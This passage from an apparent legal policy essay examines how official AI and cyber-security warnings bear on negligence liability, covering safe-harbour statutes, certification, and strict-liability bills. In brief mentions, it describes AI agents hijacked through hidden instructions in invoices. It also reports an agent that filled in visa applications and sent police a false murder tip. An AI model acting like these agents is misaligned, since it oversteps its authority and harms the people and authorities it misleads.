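In the example of the control and the file, the company buys the file only because courts accept it. Research on discrimination law suggests that courts sometimes do accept such evidence. The sociologist Lauren Edelman argued that when a law is vague, employers respond by creating visible structures that show they are paying attention, such as equal opportunity offices and complaints procedures. In a 2011 study of 1,024 American federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges had become more likely over time to treat the existence of such structures as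 a sign that an employer was not discriminating. Judges were most likely to do so when the case depended on something they could not observe directly.

Judges also have trouble observing whether an AI control works, so they may treat AI governance committees just as generously. But an AI control is easier to test than an employer's intentions in a discrimination case, because an expert can send a company's AI agent an invoice containing hidden instructions and see whether the agent pays it.

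In a 2003 article on what she called cosmetic compliance, the law professor Kimberly Krawiec found little evidence that codes of conduct and other internal compliance programmes reduced misconduct. She argued that many companies use them for show, to improve their image and reduce their liability. The lack of evidence doesn't prove that the programmes fail, but it is a good reason for courts to ask what a programme changed before giving a company credit for it.

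A company can have a good policy and still have bad security, as the earlier cases of FIIG and Equifax show. Both had sensible rules on patching but failed to carry them out. After the thefts, nobody gave them credit for the rules, because investigators could see which patches were missing.

### What drug warnings changed

The FDA, the US drug regulator, has warned doctors for decades about the dangers of particular drugs, and researchers can use prescription records to measure the effects. In 2012, Stacie Dusetzina and her colleagues reviewed 49 studies of these warnings. Some warnings had a strong and immediate effect, but many had a delayed effect or none.

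Warnings about a single drug reduced its use the most. Warnings that told doctors to monitor patients more closely, for example with regular blood tests, tended to reduce use of the drug but increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Repeated warnings had larger effects, though these took time to appear. Warnings meant for one group of patients often changed the treatment of others too.

Many of the AI warnings recommend the equivalent of monitoring, including human oversight of agents and regular reviews of their access. If firms behave like doctors, some will stop using AI agents for a while, and others will check them carefully for a few months and then lose interest. A firm that dropped a useful agent because of a warning meant for riskier uses would make the same mistake as a doctor who stopped treating patients the warning wasn't meant for.

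That mistake can be serious. In 2003 and 2004, the FDA warned that antidepressants might increase suicidal thoughts in young people. Judged by prescriptions alone, the warnings would have looked successful. But a 2024 review by Stephen Soumerai and colleagues found that fewer young people were diagnosed and treated for depression afterward, and that suicide attempts and deaths rose. Other researchers dispute how much of this the warnings caused.

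### How firms responded in 2026

The best official account of how firms have reacted to the AI warnings comes from the roundtables that APRA and ASIC held in June and July 2026. Participants said that boards were paying more attention to frontier AI, but that the industry still had to move from awareness to action and firms needed to back their awareness with proof of practical testing. So by mid-2026, the letters had apparently reached their intended readers but had not yet led to much that those readers could demonstrate.

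The letters may not be the only cause of the awareness, either. For many participants, the "crystallising moment" was Anthropic's own blog post about Mythos. Participants were also speaking in front of the regulators who supervise them, which gave them good reason to sound concerned and made it harder to admit they were doing nothing.

The two regulators have since asked for evidence of preparedness rather than assurances. Some of the evidence they list would be hard to fake, such as a test in which the firm restored its systems from a backup. But they also want evidence that frontier AI has influenced a firm's governance, risk appetite or investments, and a firm could supply much of that with well-written minutes.

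*How AI is forcing boards to rethink cyber readiness* (Garaca Djurdjevic, 2026) reports a survey of 150 senior decision-makers by the Australian law firm MinterEllison. In it, 95% said their organisation had a formal AI governance framework, and 71% had experienced at least one cyber incident in the previous 12 months. At least 66% must therefore have had both. The frameworks may still be useful, because some may have been written after the incident, many incidents have nothing to do with a firm's own AI, and a well-run firm notices attacks that others miss. But frameworks are now so common that a judge can infer almost nothing about whether a firm is careful from the fact that it has one.

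The same article quotes Mark Rigotti, who runs the Australian Institute of Company Directors and had taken part in three simulated cyber attacks in the past year. He said having too many people in the room slowed the response, and unclear delegations could leave managers waiting for decisions. A firm could have both problems even if its written response plan looked sensible.

Neither the roundtables nor the survey measured whether firms had become safer, and no published study appears to have done so. Counting incidents before and after the warnings would not show this, because attackers were improving at the same time. It would be more useful to hire testers to try to hijack AI agents at firms APRA supervises and at similar firms it does not, and to repeat the tests a year later. If the supervised firms improved more, that would suggest the letters and the supervision behind them had contributed.

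### When firms choose the control

Until someone does such a study, the older evidence suggests that an AI warning is more likely to make a firm safer if it names a precaution that a court or regulator is likely to check for. The doctors changed their practice when the law specified what to do differently, and the federal agencies had deadlines. It also helps if the precaution is cheap or protects the firm from losses of its own.

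Restricting an agent's login meets all of these conditions. It costs little, it protects the firm's own money and records, and an expert can test it in an afternoon. Faster patching meets most of them, but it costs more, and private firms have no deadline by which to judge whether they have done enough.

A general request for better governance is more likely to produce paperwork than safer practice, especially when the people at risk are strangers who would struggle to prove what went wrong. Lawyers who advise several competitors will tend to recommend the same documents to all of them. Once every firm has these documents, they may become industry custom, and a judge may mistake them for reasonable care.

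Requiring human approval could make a firm safer or only better documented. The accounting firm could give a clerk the time and authority to question its agent's payments, or it could just have her click a button to approve them. Its written policy would be the same in both cases, so the client's lawyer should ask for the approval log. If the clerk had approved all 4,000 payments in a year, spending an average of two seconds on each, the firm's own records would show that nobody was checking them.

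## Laws that change what a warning does

A judge who reads that approval log decides after the event whether the accounting firm took enough care, but a legislature can settle part of that question in advance. It can excuse firms that follow a named framework, keep certain reports out of court, or make developers pay for harm however careful they were. Each of these laws changes how useful an official warning is to a claimant.

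### Safe harbours for data breaches

A safe harbour is a statutory rule that gives a defence, or a presumption of reasonable care, to firms that follow a named framework. Ohio passed an influential one in 2018. Under the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, a business that followed such a framework but lost personal data has an affirmative defence, which it must prove, to a tort claim that blames its poor security.

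The business must show that it had a written security programme that reasonably conformed to the current version of a listed framework, such as NIST's cyber security framework. The programme's scale must suit the size of the business, its resources, the sensitivity of the data and the cost of security tools. The business must also have followed the programme. Equifax and FIIG would probably have failed this last condition, because they had sensible patching rules but did not follow them.

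Suppose the payroll company with the monthly patching routine is in Ohio. When a framework changes, a business has a year to conform to the new version, but a government warning about faster attacks does not change any framework. The company could therefore argue that it still conforms after the warning. The victims' best answer is that the programme must also be designed to protect against "any anticipated threats". Once an agency has announced that criminals are exploiting flaws faster, the company would find it hard to call that threat unanticipated. The warning would then help the victims defeat the defence, although they would still have to prove negligence.

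The best argument for Ohio's approach is that it gives firms a known standard to meet. A small company that cannot predict what a jury will think can at least hire someone to check its security against a published list. The strongest objection is that a victim may get nothing even if the company left out a cheap precaution that would have stopped the theft, as long as its programme as a whole was good enough.

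The defence covers only data breaches. It would not help the dental chain whose agent deleted an allergy note, or the accounting firm whose agent paid a false invoice, since the criminal in that case took money rather than data. The list of frameworks also does not include NIST's framework for AI.

No court appears to have ruled on whether a company met Ohio's conditions. One likely reason is that a judge can seldom decide such a factual question on a motion to dismiss, and few data breach cases get further. Ohio defendants can also rely on the economic loss rule without showing the other side their security files.

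National Law Review's *Incident Response Defenses* (2025) lists seven states with some protection of this kind, including a Texas law for firms with fewer than 250 employees. Iowa's version has an unusual condition that a company can use the defence only if its security programme costs at least as much to run as its "most recently calculated maximum probable loss value", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Iowa calculates this value by multiplying the possible damage by its probability, much as the Hand formula does. For the payroll company, a 2% chance of a $10 million loss gives $200,000. If a warning led the company to raise its estimate to 6%, it would have to spend $600,000 a year to keep the defence.

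Iowa's rule therefore responds to warnings, but not very sensibly. A company can keep using the old figure until its next calculation, and the rule measures spending rather than results. A company that spent $600,000 on software it barely used could pass this part of the test, while one that removed most of its risk for $90,000 could fail.

A 2025 Nebraska statute protects private organisations from class actions over cyber security events unless they were at least grossly negligent. Crowell & Moring's *Reducing Your Exposure* describes it as a class action shield. A hotel guest who has lost $900 can still sue alone, but a lawyer is unlikely to take her case. To bring a class action, she and the other guests would have to show more than the hotel chain's failure to read a warning it should have read. An email showing that a manager read the warning and refused a free fix might be enough.

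### Texas, Colorado and AI frameworks

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, refers to NIST's work on AI but offers limited help to a defendant in a negligence case. It mainly prohibits developing or deploying AI for certain harmful purposes, such as inciting people to harm themselves or unlawfully discriminating against them. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it.

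A defendant can escape liability under the act if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. An internal review qualifies if the defendant substantially complies with NIST's risk management profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave, qualifies even if the defendant does not follow NIST's guidance.

The best argument for this defence is that it rewards a company for looking for problems. Ramakrishnan was concerned that developers may avoid investigating their models because the results could help claimants. In Texas, the results can also help the developer. But the act does not stop an injured person from using the same results in a negligence claim. If the accounting firm were in Texas, its client could still bring an ordinary negligence claim for her lost money, and the firm could cite the NIST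 profile only as evidence of care.

Colorado came closer to writing negligence law for AI. Its 2024 act required developers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan, to take reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of discrimination. A company that carried out the act's specific duties would have had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care, so the attorney general would have had to prove that the company had not taken such care. An official warning about a particular kind of biased system could have helped prove this. Following NIST's AI framework was also part of a separate defence for companies that found and corrected their own violations.

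Colorado's act never took effect. The state postponed it from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that starts in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people when automated systems influence important decisions about them. It drops both the general duty of care and the presumption. No court appears to have applied the Texas defence.

### Certification in exchange for protection

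Statutes that name a framework depend on someone keeping it up to date. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes giving that job to private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. A frontier AI developer could choose to apply to one of these bodies for certification, which would require it to meet a heightened standard of care. In return, it would be protected from tort claims over its customers' misuse of its models.

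Ball argues that rules aimed at individual models go out of date because developers change their models almost weekly. The certifiers could instead examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally. Several certifiers would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. The safeguards Ball considers worth encouraging include resistance to prompt injection and monitoring for illicit requests.

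Under this scheme, a victim could no longer use a warning about misuse against a certified developer, but a certifier could make the recommended precaution a condition of keeping the certificate. The strongest argument for the proposal is that a certifier could act on a warning within weeks, whereas a court can consider it only after somebody has suffered harm, perhaps years later.

One objection is that certification may reward paperwork. Suppose a developer has the same figures as the company in the example of the control and the file. Its expected liability for misuse is $300,000 a year, and certification would remove all of it. If the only certifier required the $200,000 control, the developer would buy it, even if courts would have given it no credit for the control. But if a second certifier required only the $50,000 file, the developer would save $150,000 by using that one. Victims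 would then be unable to sue, and the control would not be in place to protect them. Without certification, a developer with only the file would still have a 30% chance of being liable, even if the judge was too impressed by the file.

Ball includes safeguards against this sort of race to the bottom. Whether they would work depends largely on what a certifier has to check and what it loses if it is wrong. By trying to make the developer's model help with a crime, a certifier can learn things that it can't learn from reading the developer's misuse policy. The government would also have to be willing to remove a lenient certifier even if its customers liked it.

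### Reports that stay out of court

A US statute, 49 U.S.C. 1154(b), bars the use of any part of a National Transportation Safety Board accident report in a suit for damages over a matter mentioned in the report. The board investigates air crashes and other transport accidents. In practice, the statute keeps out the board's conclusions about the cause, but courts usually admit its investigators' separate factual reports, and each side can hire its own experts. In *Rainey*, the jury read the Navy investigator's opinion that the pilots were probably to blame. A jury could not have read the board's opinion about a similar civilian crash.

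Some cyber incident reports have similar protection. A 2022 federal act provides for companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power and water, to report serious incidents to CISA within 72 hours. It keeps those reports out of evidence, along with documents created solely to prepare them. It does not protect the underlying facts, so a claimant can still ask for, for example, any server logs showing that the company ignored an intruder for two months.

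The argument for such bars is that people tell investigators more when their words cannot be used against them in court. The lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed were discouraging written reports after cyber attacks because the reports could be used in lawsuits. Agencies also need to hear about incidents to write useful warnings. If a hospital reports how a criminal hijacked its AI agent, the bar deprives that hospital's patients of a piece of evidence, but the agency can tell other hospitals what to change. A patient who later sues one of those hospitals may be able to use the agency's warning to show that the hospital should have known of the risk.

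That exchange is harder on victims of AI than on victims of air crashes. A crash victim's experts can examine wreckage and flight recorders, but the logs that explain an AI agent's behaviour may exist only on the developer's computers. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (October 2026) predicted countless court fights over AI "with a historic paper trail to tap". A broad bar would take away part of that trail from the people who most need it. A narrower bar could protect what a company tells investigators about its mistakes while requiring the company to preserve its logs and give them to anyone with a valid claim.

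Companies also report late for reasons other than fear of lawsuits. One of Anthropic's agents tried to fill in visa applications and sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder, and the company told the governments concerned only months later. According to *Strict liability is gaining traction* (Kahn, 2026), the company seems to have found the incidents only recently, while reviewing its logs. Keeping the report out of court would not have helped it notice them sooner.

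### Paying without proof of carelessness

Under strict liability, a claimant would not have to prove that a reasonable developer would have foreseen the harm, so it would usually not matter what warnings officials had published or whether the developer had read them.

Porcaro thinks American courts could treat advanced AI this way under existing tort law. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a bill for legislatures to adopt. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm that their models cause. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. The harm can come from one event or add up over any 12 months.

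The bill covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause such harm. A developer could not defend itself by saying the model acted on its own. If several developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover full damages from any one of them, and the developers would then divide the cost among themselves. Deployers would be exempt from the new liability, and a developer could not use a contract to make them cover its losses. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injuries.

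Warnings would still have some value as evidence under this bill. A developer that publishes a model's weights would be strictly liable for five years for catastrophic harm that others cause with them, but only if the harm was *reasonably foreseeable*. An official warning that criminals were adapting a particular kind of open model to attack power stations would be good evidence that such an attack was foreseeable. The bill also would not change existing negligence claims. The harm to the dental patient and the hotel guest was far from catastrophic, so warnings would count as much in their cases as they do now.

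The best argument for the bill is that victims would have less to prove. The Future of Life Institute points out that developers keep their design, training and safety decisions inside their own laboratories, where victims cannot see them. Under strict liability, victims would not have to reconstruct those decisions, but they would still have to show which model caused the harm.

Kahn reports that strict liability was gaining support in October 2026, but warns that it might not work, could curtail open-source AI and might push AI companies into their customers' businesses. It might not work partly because a developer cannot lose more than its assets, a limit that applies equally to this bill and to negligence law. Requiring insurance would help, if any insurer would sell enough cover.

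The worry about open source is serious because a developer that has published its weights cannot take them back. It might have to pay damages in the fourth year for a use it could not stop. The foreseeability requirement limits this liability, but each official warning would weaken that protection by making more uses foreseeable. Some people would see that as a reason to support the bill.

If a developer has to pay for catastrophes that its customers help to cause, it may prefer to take over some of their business so that it can control how the model is used. For example, instead of selling access to a company that manages electricity networks, it could offer to manage the networks itself. That might be safer, but it would also concentrate control in fewer companies. A deployer that the bill exempts might also be less careful, although a victim could still sue it for negligence.

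### The political argument in late 2026

By September 2026, senior figures in and around the US administration were presenting liability as the main answer to dangerous AI. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, responding to warnings from the industry, said the government would not give AI companies a "liability shield". A safety researcher at Anthropic had put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade at no more than 10%, and Bessent objected to companies asking for protection after an employee had said this. He also called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of the OpenAI management".

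*Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, thought existing liability laws would work better than new rules. President Trump rejected new safeguards but said the Justice Department should intervene if models got out of hand. On 9 October, his new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told companies to disclose incidents "immediately" and remedy any harm, but did not say what would happen if they failed to do so.

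That statement could help a claimant harmed because a developer stayed silent about a dangerous agent, since the developer would struggle to argue that nobody had asked it to speak up. But the statement would not create a duty to the claimant or overcome the economic loss rule. The legal experts in Eastland's article also doubted that existing law was strong enough. Ben Hayum, a research assistant at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told her it was unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for securing their models so that they don't contribute to harm.

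*Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, by the scientist and AI critic Marcus (2026), supports liability but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. Marcus calls liability pointless without the right regulation. That is an exaggeration, since companies already pay to settle data breach claims, but he is right that the two are not alternatives. A company can respond to a general warning by producing written policies, whereas a regulator can require it to test its agents before anyone gets hurt.

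Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports a bipartisan push in the Senate to make both the makers and the users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable for misuse. The senators argued that this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents. An earlier bill, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products. Claimants may now have to persuade a court that product liability law applies to software, and the bill would remove that obstacle. Criminal liability would make warnings important in another way, because serious crimes usually require proof of what the defendant actually knew. A letter that someone at the company had opened would then be much better evidence than one that nobody there had read, even if a careful company would have found it.

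British opinion was divided over whether the law needed to change. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) summarises the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's view that victims have remedies without a special liability law for AI. But in September Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights complained in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that developers had "far too much freedom" to pass liability on to deployers, which often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed inadequate liability and redress, and the absence of mandatory incident reporting, among ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety.

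The taskforce and the committees may both be right. A patient whose clinic used a faulty AI agent may have a sound claim in English law but be unable to afford the experts she needs to prove it. If the developer's contract with the clinic makes the clinic bear all the losses, the developer has less reason to fix the agent.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee suggested that a statutory duty requiring AI developers to prevent harm may be part of the answer. The legal significance of official warnings would depend on how the duty was worded. If Parliament required developers to take *reasonable steps* to prevent harm, courts would have to ask what a developer should have known, and official warnings would be among the first evidence they considered. If it required developers to prevent the harm outright, the lack of a warning would not be a defence.
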